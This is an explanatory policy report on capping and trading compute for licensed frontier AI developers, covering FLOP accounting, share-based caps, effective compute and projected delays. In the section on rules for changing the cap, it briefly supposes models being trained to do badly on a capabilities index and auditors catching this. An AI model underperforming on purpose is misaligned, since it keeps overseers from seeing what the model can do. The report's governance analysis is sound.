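# Compute quotas for licensed frontier AI developers, and whether to make them tradeable

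## What a compute quota is and who has proposed one

A compute quota is a limit on how much computing power a licensed AI developer may use to build its models in a given period. The idea comes from pollution control and fisheries, where governments set a total limit, give each company or boat a share, and in some schemes let holders trade their shares. No government yet limits AI developers this way, but several researchers have proposed it, for quite different reasons. During 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies began publicly asking for slower development.

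### Training compute

Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of these calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Running a finished model to answer users' questions, called inference, also takes compute.

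*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the largest training runs at close to 10^27 FLOP. It also gives a price of $30,000 and a top speed of about 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second for the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. At half that speed, finishing a run of that size in a year would take about 470,000 H100s, which would cost some $14 billion. Because companies mix chips of many makes, analysts usually convert everything into H100-equivalents, or multiples of one H100. Training runs also keep growing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimated that their compute was doubling about every six months, or quadrupling each year.

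Compute suits regulators partly because they can measure it. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* points out that cloud companies already track use to the GPU-hour (one hour's work by one AI chip), whereas ruling on what a model is capable of takes a good deal of judgement. Frontier training also needs so many expensive chips and so much electricity that nobody can buy them without leaving a trail. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how regulators could follow companies' chips and energy to tell which were scaling up, and could roughly guess how capable the next model would be from "scaling laws", the regular relation between a model's training compute and its performance. That account covers a period when most progress came from pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from a mass of data.

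The supply of chips is also concentrated, so a government that wanted to count them would have few companies and factories to check. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), only a few companies can design AI chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories in the world can make them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of global AI compute.

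Compute is only a stand-in for what regulators worry about. Christoph, who favours regulating it, concedes that "compute is not harm". Researchers also keep finding better algorithms and data, so a model trained next year on a given number of FLOP will be more capable than one trained last year on the same number. A fixed limit will therefore allow more capable models over time unless someone lowers it.

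### Licences, thresholds and caps

Under a licensing regime, only developers approved by a regulator may build frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models of the day, and all of them follow common rules on matters such as testing and security. If there were only one licensee, such as a national project, the regulator could tell it how much compute to use. With several licensees, the regulator has to divide a total among them. The aggregate cap is the most compute that all licensees together may use in a period, and a quota is the limit on one licensee. A regulator may also issue allowances, each permitting the use of a fixed amount of compute, which makes trading possible.

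People often confuse quotas with thresholds. A threshold is an amount of compute above which duties apply. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on frontier AI, both use thresholds. Developers above the threshold must, for example, report to the authorities, test their models for dangerous capabilities, or publish a safety framework. Once they have met these duties, they may train a model ten times larger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", which fairly describes how these laws use one.

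Some proposals contain a third kind of rule, a limit on the size of any single training run. If a company trained three models in a year at 4 × 10^26 FLOP each, this limit would apply to each run, not to the total of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

- Under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it may train all three, and it owes the regulator reports and tests on each.
- Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run, it may train none of them. It may, however, train twelve models of 10^26 each, for exactly the same total.
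- Under a yearly quota of 10^27 FLOP, it may train two of the three, or drop the plan and put everything into one much larger model.

A limit on run size controls how big the biggest model gets, but a regulator who also worries about how much model-building goes on needs a quota as well.

### The proposals and what they are for

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted an early treaty in 2023 that would have banned AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulated those between 10^21 and 10^24. An annual conference would have reviewed these thresholds. Miotti and Wasil called this a global compute cap, although in the terms above it limits the compute of each system and doesn't limit the total. The treaty aimed to stop anyone from building human-level AI until an international agency had compelling evidence that it could be done safely.

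Two years later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, chose the same figure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and restrict research into better algorithms. They want to postpone superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit, and the runs that Bornstein and Bedi describe are nearly a thousand times over it.

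*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, recommends a course called Plan A. Plan A also rests on a deal between the United States and China, but development continues. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, then advance together under a common ceiling on capabilities. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate, and superintelligence is not built until 2040. The group wants both to delay superintelligence and to keep any one company or country from getting sole control of the technology. The ceiling limits what models can do, so it is not a compute quota, but Plan A also limits growth in the production of new compute and robots to fourfold a year. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* gives figures for 2032, when the American cap is 5 billion H100-equivalents and permits have become the expensive bottleneck.

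Christoph's article, which the World Economic Forum published in February 2026, comes closest to proposing a full tradeable quota. A regulator would cap total compute for high-stakes training runs and issue permits that developers could trade. Developers that show better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same compute. He wants this to give companies a financial reason to invest in safety, and he wants the money from permit auctions to pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that have none. He does not say how large the cap should be or whether it should slow AI development.

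In January 2026, Bornstein and Bedi proposed a cap-and-trade system for inference, meant to make companies run their models with less computation rather than to slow AI progress. They expect it to cut emissions and to help academics and small companies, who could earn money by being efficient. They estimate that OpenAI alone uses around 10^27 FLOP a year answering prompts, about as much as a frontier training run.

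The newest proposal is also the closest to something a government could adopt quickly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit each company to using 15% of its compute for capabilities R&D, which includes experiments, data generation, training and any internal use of AI to support these. Companies would publish audited disclosures to show compliance. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI research by AI systems begins to run away. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A. Earlier, in August, their colleagues proposed minimums in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least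 25% for safety research that they must publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Both proposals limit shares of compute rather than amounts, so a company that doubles its chips could double its capabilities research.

These aims conflict, most clearly over inference. Bornstein and Bedi would restrict it to save electricity. Larsen and Dean would expand it, because chips that are serving customers are not building the next model. In their example company, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, while the share used for capabilities R&D falls from 64% to 19%. If a government capped only inference, developers could move the spare chips into training, which might well speed up frontier development by accident.

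If the main goal is to limit energy use, a quota can treat all FLOP on a given chip as more or less alike. To slow AI down, the regulator has to find a way to identify the compute that makes models better. If the goal is to spread access, a common ceiling helps because it holds back only the leaders, whereas a tight aggregate cap split among many companies could leave each of them with too little compute for even one frontier model.

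### Where matters stand in December 2026

The companies' positions have changed considerably in a few months. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. They wanted the option to slow down but did not yet ask anyone to do so (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

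By September, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk had all said that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In an essay, Amodei proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop better versions of themselves. He compared the limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent, and ranked it as the hardest of the international agreements he discussed. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown that same month, and that Amodei conceded a verifiable limit between the United States and China may be out of reach.

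At the start of December, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft called for rules on frontier AI on the same day. Amodei's proposal is the most detailed. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and he suggested that governments should be able to block training or releases. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of this pause, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer delay, perhaps nine months.

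A 90-day pause of this kind is not a quota, because a developer could still use as many FLOP as it liked with older models. The pause slows progress by keeping the developer's best model out of AI research, and access to that model may turn out to matter more than chips. But it sets no compute allowance that a regulator could divide among developers or let them trade.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release. That would license models one at a time, whereas a quota would need a regulator that also licensed developers and knew how much compute each was using. The White House has given frontier developers until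 December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### An invented regime for worked examples

Because there is no real quota to study, the worked examples in this report use a hypothetical country that licenses five frontier developers, A, B, C, D and E, and sets an aggregate cap of 5 × 10^27 FLOP a year. Neither the companies nor the cap comes from a proposal by any government or researcher.

The cap equals five training runs of the size that Bornstein and Bedi reported at the start of 2026. It would keep about 2.4 million H100s busy all year at half their top speed. If the regulator split it equally, each licensee would get 10^27 FLOP, enough for one such run, with nothing left for experiments, failed attempts or a second model.

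## Choosing what the quota counts

The invented country's cap of 5 × 10^27 FLOP a year means little until the regulator decides which FLOP to count. A developer's chips run experiments, train models, write training data, answer customers' questions and sometimes sit idle. A regulator could cap the compute in any one training run, all the compute a developer uses to build models over a period, or the share of its compute that goes to making models more capable. Instead of FLOP, it could cap the chips a developer owns or the electricity it uses.

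If the aim is to slow AI development, total development compute is probably the best of these units, although it is hard to define. A quota set as a share of a company's compute is quicker to introduce, but the amount it allows grows with the company.

### The compute formula

A regulator can estimate the FLOP in a training run from four numbers:

total FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

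Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that it reaches. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. The run uses 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The speed depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but rougher. The round figure of 10^15 is for 16-bit numbers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 9.89 × 10^14 for the Nvidia H800, which has the same top speed as the H100. At 8 bits the H100 can do 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent by that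 figure. For the same 100,000 chips and 90 days, the answer varies as follows.

| Speed per chip (FLOP per second) | Utilisation | Total FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 × 10^14 (Bornstein and Bedi's figure) | 40% | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 9.89 × 10^14 (16-bit) | 15% | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 9.89 × 10^14 (16-bit) | 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 1.979 × 10^15 (8-bit) | 40% | 6.2 × 10^26 |

Bornstein and Bedi's speed for the H100 is about an eighth of the 16-bit figure, probably because it leaves out the specialised circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. With the 16-bit figure, about 320,000 H100s at half speed would use up the invented country's yearly cap, rather than 2.4 million. Any law that sets a quota in FLOP therefore needs an official table of chip speeds.

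Developers would also adapt to how the quota treats numerical precision. If the regulator counts every operation equally, a developer with spare chips will use 16-bit arithmetic even where 8-bit would be enough, to get more out of each operation. If the regulator estimates FLOP from chip time, assuming 16-bit speed, the developer can switch to 8-bit and do up to twice as many operations as the regulator estimates. Weighting each operation by its number of bits would largely remove both incentives.

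Utilisation is harder to determine, because only the developer knows it. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, they assume 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. Larsen and Dean avoid the problem by counting GPU-hours, adjusted for the type of chip. But under that measure, a developer that raised its utilisation from 20% to 40% could do twice as much arithmetic with the same quota.

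### Limits on a single run

A developer could try to get around a limit on each training run by splitting one run into several, so the rules would need to add up separate runs. An easier way around the limit would be to shift compute to other development work, which already uses most of it.

Denain and Wu found that the final training runs behind released models took 9.6% of spending on research and development (R&D) compute at OpenAI in 2024, compared with 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently than large runs do.

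Suppose licensee A has an annual quota of 10^27 FLOP and, like OpenAI, uses about a tenth of its development compute for final runs. If the quota covers only final runs, A can use about 10^28 FLOP on development in total. If the quota covers all development compute and A keeps the same split, it can use about 10^26 FLOP on final runs.

A cap on pre-training alone would be weaker still. When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to a 2025 article that Epoch AI, a research group, wrote with staff from Google DeepMind. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length, has since changed that. The article gives the example of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built by training GPT-4o further, with less than 10% additional compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o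 scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. A developer under a pre-training cap would get all of that improvement without using any more of its quota.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero gained even more, going from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition through reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. In 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At that rate, reasoning compute would grow from a tenth of pre-training compute to more than all of it in well under a year. OpenAI had used around 100 times more training compute with each generation until GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates took less than GPT-4.5.

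### What development compute should include

A quota on total development compute would have to cover several kinds of work besides pre-training:

- Reinforcement learning. Much of the compute here goes on running the model to produce its attempts, so a rule that exempted all inference would exempt a good part of it.
- Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating it took about 25% of the pre-training budget. Epoch AI notes that the EU's AI Act counts this compute, whereas President Biden's executive order on AI, now defunct, did not.
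- Reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Developers may have to generate millions of answers to train one.
- Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to copy a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.
- Experiments, failed runs and models that the developer never releases.

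Distillation shows one advantage of counting by the year instead of by the run. Under a limit on each run, the regulator has to decide how much of the teacher's compute to count toward the student's limit, and may have to count it again for the next student. Under a yearly total, the compute used to train the teacher counts once, when it is used, and so does the compute used to generate the student's training data. This works only if a licensee trained the teacher. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model, to train its own model.

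The case for counting experiments is stronger than their individual size suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that if regulators only delay training runs, researchers will keep finding better algorithms that go unused. Progress could then jump when the regulator approves a run, and rivals might steal the algorithms before then.

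*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. In this model, if a company cut its R&D compute from 64% of its chips to 15% and lost no labour, progress would fall to about 52% of its former pace. The real fall would probably be larger, because some research labour now comes from AI, which needs chips too. But the exponents are a modelling choice, and nobody has tested them against a cut of that size.

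Even a quota that covered all of this would not cover everything that makes AI more useful. People can find better algorithms without using much compute. Models in use also get better results by working for longer. *Beyond Compute* (2025) describes systems that make hundreds or thousands of attempts at one problem. Tools such as web search improve results further. This work runs on the chips that serve customers, so limiting it would mean capping inference as well.

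A FLOP count also doesn't reflect which model is doing the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) weigh a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities against a deployment lag, which would make companies use older models for AI research. They think the cap is similarly good or slightly better, but would ideally have both, because the cap slows progress immediately and the lag has more effect in the long run.

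### Chips and electricity

If the quota counts chips, the regulator doesn't need to know what they are used for, and a company can't keep a large stock of chips on customer work that it could switch to training overnight. But ownership is the wrong thing to count. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and much of that serves its cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. A cap on chips owned would barely constrain Anthropic, and any company it did constrain could sell its chips and rent them back.

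The regulator would have to count all the chips a company can use, whether it owns or rents them. Even then, the cap would restrict both training and running models for customers. A developer short of chips would turn customers away and keep its chips for training, which is the opposite of what a regulator trying to slow development would want.

Electricity is easy to meter, and a limit on it suits a government mainly concerned with energy use, but it's a poor measure of compute. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, counting its share of the surrounding equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and does the work of 2.53 H100s. A developer that replaced its H100s with GB200s could do roughly 75% more computing on the same electricity.

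Converting power back into compute also leaves a wide margin of error. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this equals 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The range is wide partly because it is unclear whether OpenAI's figure covers only computing equipment or whole buildings, including cooling.

### Capping a share of compute

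The newest proposals set limits as percentages because the government can apply the same percentage to every company at once, without first deciding how much compute each deserves. How much a given percentage would constrain companies depends on what they do now, and the public figures on that are incomplete.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40. In the periods they disclosed, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives a snapshot of how the company allocates compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's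 R&D compute in one week of July, and AI-led research about 12%.

The AI Futures Project's August minimums would force a large change. They reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities. If R&D still takes about 60% of Anthropic's compute, the 6% of R&D compute that goes to safety is less than 4% of the total, so Anthropic would need to increase safety's share about sevenfold. A company could count compute it donates to outside safety nonprofits towards the 25%.

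The minimum share for customers lets companies keep earning money from chips they would otherwise train on. Raising it to 100% would amount to a pause, though companies could stockpile training data beforehand and people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. The AI Futures Project expects some safety research to improve capabilities too. It models this as equivalent to another 5% of compute, so its proposal in effect leaves 10% for improving capabilities.

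The AI Futures Project also anticipates ways round the customer minimum. A developer could sell access to an outside firm, have that firm generate training data with the model, and buy the data back. It could also train on its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customer data. Larsen and Dean instead count customer inference that feeds back into training as capabilities compute. In their example company, this adds 2% to the 64% used for capabilities R&D.

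Because the limit is a share of total compute, a developer can also meet it by enlarging the total. Cloud companies run some developers' AI models for their own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's use of OpenAI models may come to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own compute. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute may use 15% for capabilities. If it can also count 25 units that a cloud partner runs, its limit rises from 15 units to nearly 19, even though it serves its customers exactly as before. The regulator needs a rule on whether compute run by partners counts toward the total. It also needs a rule on idle chips, or companies will find it worthwhile to own spare ones.

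The customer minimum would also be hard on companies with few customers. Z.ai spent about 95% of its compute budget on R&D in the first half of 2025. To raise the customer share to 70%, a company like that would have to give its service away or leave most of its chips idle.

The larger weakness of a share cap is that total compute spending keeps growing. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's is tripling annually. If a company cut its capabilities share from 64% to 15% while its spending quadrupled every year, its capabilities budget would return to its old level in just over a year. If spending tripled, it would take about 16 months. Falling chip prices would shorten both times. A share cap can therefore hold capabilities compute down for a while, but a regulator that wants to do so for longer will also need to limit the absolute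 amount.

### The line between capabilities and other research

Whether the quota is a share or an amount, somebody has to decide which work counts. Larsen and Dean count compute with any positive effect on capabilities, including compute for work that also improves safety. They exclude both the classifiers that watch for misuse and R&D with only minimal effects on capabilities. Companies would sort their logged jobs using AI and human judgement, and outside auditors would check the results.

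Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities compute, which is hard to define because some safety research also improves capabilities. A method that stops a model from cheating on programming tasks makes it safer and also a better programmer. Research into how a model reaches its answers may show its developers how to improve it. Once capabilities compute is scarce, every company has a reason to describe such projects as safety work, and its staff will know far more about them than the regulator does. Larsen and Dean's test is whether a company could use its "non-capabilities" compute to gain much in capabilities. If it couldn't, mistakes about individual projects don't matter much.

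Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, start with a rule that counts all of a company's work, which would be simple and nearly impossible to cheat. They then add exemptions so that companies can do safety research and outsiders can use the models and learn what the models can do. When in doubt, they would count the work, because wrongly counting a harmless project does less damage than missing one that speeds up AI. They would mostly ignore activities that need little compute. If the definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and product development.

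The Institute for Progress (IFP) uses a narrower category, automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks. Companies would have an incentive to move resources out of that research only once it crossed a threshold. This would leave more ordinary research alone, but regulators would have to judge how dangerous each activity is as well as its purpose.

The AI Futures Project tries to make the line between safety and capabilities research matter less. Under its plan, auditors check that the company has published its code and results, and need not rule on whether a project is really safety research. A company that used the 25% for capabilities research would pay for all the compute and share the findings with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. This seems better than asking officials to judge researchers' intentions, but any capabilities research that does slip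 through reaches everybody, including developers outside the regime.

Publication could also make the safety research worse. A company would not want to test safety methods on its production code if it had to publish that code, and methods that work on an older or simpler system may fail on the real one. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies withhold details of a model's design, with auditors approving each exception and ensuring that any capabilities findings are still published. It would set the minimum for safety research at about 5% to start, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it on capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the arrangement produced useful safety work. As a close alternative, auditors would check that the work is safety research, estimate how much the company's frontier models could gain from it, and adjust the minimum to match.

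## Setting the cap and deciding when it changes

Once the regulator has decided which FLOP to count, it has to choose how many to allow and when to change the number. It could fix the cap, raise it on a published schedule, raise it only when there is evidence that going further is safe, or lower it as developers get more out of each FLOP. A fixed cap becomes less strict every year as algorithms improve, probably quite fast.

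### Effective compute

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks how better algorithms, data and training techniques let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation. Effective compute puts those gains and the raw FLOP into one number:

effective compute = FLOP used × efficiency gain since the base year

Suppose efficiency triples every year. The invented country's cap of 5 × 10^27 FLOP is then equivalent to 15 × 10^27 base-year FLOP after one year, 45 × 10^27 after two and 135 × 10^27 after three. To hold effective compute constant, the regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. The table compares this with a fixed cap and one that doubles each year.

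| Rule | Cap after three years (FLOP) | Effective compute (base-year FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 5 × 10^27 | 1.35 × 10^29 |
| Doubles every year | 4 × 10^28 | 1.08 × 10^30 |
| Falls to a third every year | 1.9 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^27 |

Under the falling cap, each of the five licensees would have about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP in the third year, less than 4% of what one of the largest training runs used at the start of 2026.

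### How fast training becomes more efficient

A threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is a reasonable middle estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, Amodei's guess of roughly fourfold a year, and a threefold yearly gain from *The Price of Progress* (2025). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5-fold.

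Of these, the *Price of Progress* figure needs the most care because it starts from the falling price of using models. Cheaper chips and competition between companies also lower prices, so the paper looks only at open models and divides out the fall in hardware prices to reach its threefold figure. A regulator who lowered a training cap in line with raw prices would cut it much too far.

Other estimates differ widely from threefold. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute for a given capability falls several times a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per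 Year* looks at the cheapest model yet to reach each level of capability and gets about 60-fold a year. The choice of rate matters a great deal for the invented country.

| Efficiency gain per year | Fixed cap after three years (base-year FLOP) | Cap that would hold effective compute constant (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6× | 2.0 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 3× | 1.35 × 10^29 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| 10× | 5 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^24 |
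| 60× | 1.1 × 10^33 | 2.3 × 10^22 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 1.6-fold figure leaves out improvements in data, which Epoch AI suspects account for most of the progress. The 60-fold figure describes developers reaching a level that someone else has already reached, and they can probably learn from the leader's published methods and its models' answers. A regulator can use that rate to estimate how soon companies outside the regime could copy last year's frontier. For a cap on the leaders, a figure between threefold and tenfold is the better guess.

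A cap would also slow algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute to find and test improvements. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where it made little difference, but it became important once models grew. If licensees can't run large models, they will miss some gains of this kind, and a cap that fell to a third of its previous level every year would reduce effective compute instead of holding it constant. So it seems unwise to write any particular rate into law. The regulator could instead measure progress each year and use that to set the next cap.

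### Rules for changing the cap

A fixed cap is easy to explain, and companies can plan around it. A scheduled rise is just as predictable and leaves fewer chips idle, but algorithmic progress multiplies the growth in compute, so a cap that doubles each year lets effective compute grow sixfold. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a compromise in which the cap on R&D compute rises at a rate the government can adjust.

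A falling cap controls effective compute best but is the hardest to maintain. Companies would face a cut every year while their chips multiplied, and if quotas are set as shares of the cap, each cut would shrink every licensee's quota at once. Allowances saved from looser years would soften each cut.

Lifland calls a limit that applies throughout "unconditional", and one that depends on risk assessments or capability tests "conditional". The AI Futures Project suggests a mild conditional rule. The government would track frontier models, including unreleased ones, on a common index of capabilities and tighten or loosen the compute shares accordingly. A company might train its models to do badly on the index. The group thinks auditors could catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and having AI auditors review the company's research.

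Its more ambitious rule caps risk instead of compute. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep it below, say, 1% a month. That is an enormous risk to permit, given that the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But the group thinks that staying below even 1% might be very hard while AI is improving rapidly.

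The best argument for conditional rules is that they can save the slowdown for when it is most useful. A constant share gains most of its extra time at relatively low capability levels, but time is more valuable later, when the risk is higher and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research. Conditional rules also reward companies for using safer but less efficient methods. However, they depend on assessors' judgement. Companies will press assessors for favourable answers, and a hostile government could use assessors to punish a company it dislikes.

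Regulators may not lose much by committing early, however. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, little is lost by committing to constant shares before anyone knows how well the safety research will turn out, unless that research also advances capabilities, as some of it does.

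### MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP

MIRI's proposed treaty contains the best-documented attempt to choose a number, but it limits the compute used in each run and does not cap the total. The invented country's cap would cover 5,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to reach dangerous capabilities, and therefore argues for a conservative limit. The treaty's drafters looked for a level at which they expected models to be safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, and left some room for those algorithms to improve. They set the limit slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to train V3. They point out that arms treaties have set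 limits below current levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required navies to scrap dozens of large warships.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and anyone can download many of them. The treaty couldn't stop people from using these models, so it sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on training them further. Few individuals own 16 H100s, which would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

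One objection is that the limit is far too low, since developers have trained models on hundreds of times more compute without a catastrophe. MIRI replies that setting the limit too high could be disastrous, and that it has to allow for progress before and after the treaty takes effect. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10^24 FLOP five years from now will be equivalent to a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today.

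That calculation also supports the opposite complaint, that no fixed limit can last. Scher and colleagues accept this, which is why they want to restrict research into algorithms too. Without that restriction, the size of computer that inspectors need to watch would fall by two-thirds every year, until they had to watch ordinary home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. A research ban is a major drawback, but the treaty would be hard to defend without it. The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

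Another objection, from people who want AI to help with safety research, is that a low cap also holds back the AI systems that could do it. One of Plan A's authors estimates a 95% chance of a great future under a well-run ten-year version of Plan A, 50% under ten years of crude compute caps with no exemption for safety work, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that even crude caps would be much better than no slowdown.

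### How much delay a cap produces

The year's delay that Larsen and Dean expect from their 15% cap is a rough estimate of how much later an intelligence explosion, the runaway phase of AI improving AI, would begin. Their colleagues' August proposals relied on the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress, and an estimate of this kind depends heavily on assumptions like the ones it makes:

- Capability depends on the effective compute that has gone into training over time.
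- Software improves mainly through experiments, which need chips, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. The strength of this link comes from a poll of AI researchers.
- A company that loses compute cuts experiments, AI researchers and training runs in equal proportion.
- Training is one continuous process. Real developers sometimes start a model from scratch, which is much harder with fewer chips, so a real cut would probably slow them somewhat more.

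On these assumptions, a tenfold cut in R&D compute slows progress about sixfold in the median case, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. Reducing R&D's share of compute from 64% to 15% is a little over a fourfold cut, which would slow progress about threefold by the same relation, or about twofold by Tadepalli's software-only formula. Either way, the effect of a share cap fades as companies add chips.

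Freezing the amount does far more. In one run of the AI Futures Model, AI fully automates software engineering in 2030. If experiment and training compute stop growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* also predicts a delay, using different data. It infers that if compute growth halves, so will growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured in human working time. Under OpenAI's projections of its compute, AI would manage month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the current trend suggests. That calculation leaves out AI speeding up its own research, so it probably exaggerates how much a cap would achieve in the period regulators worry about most.

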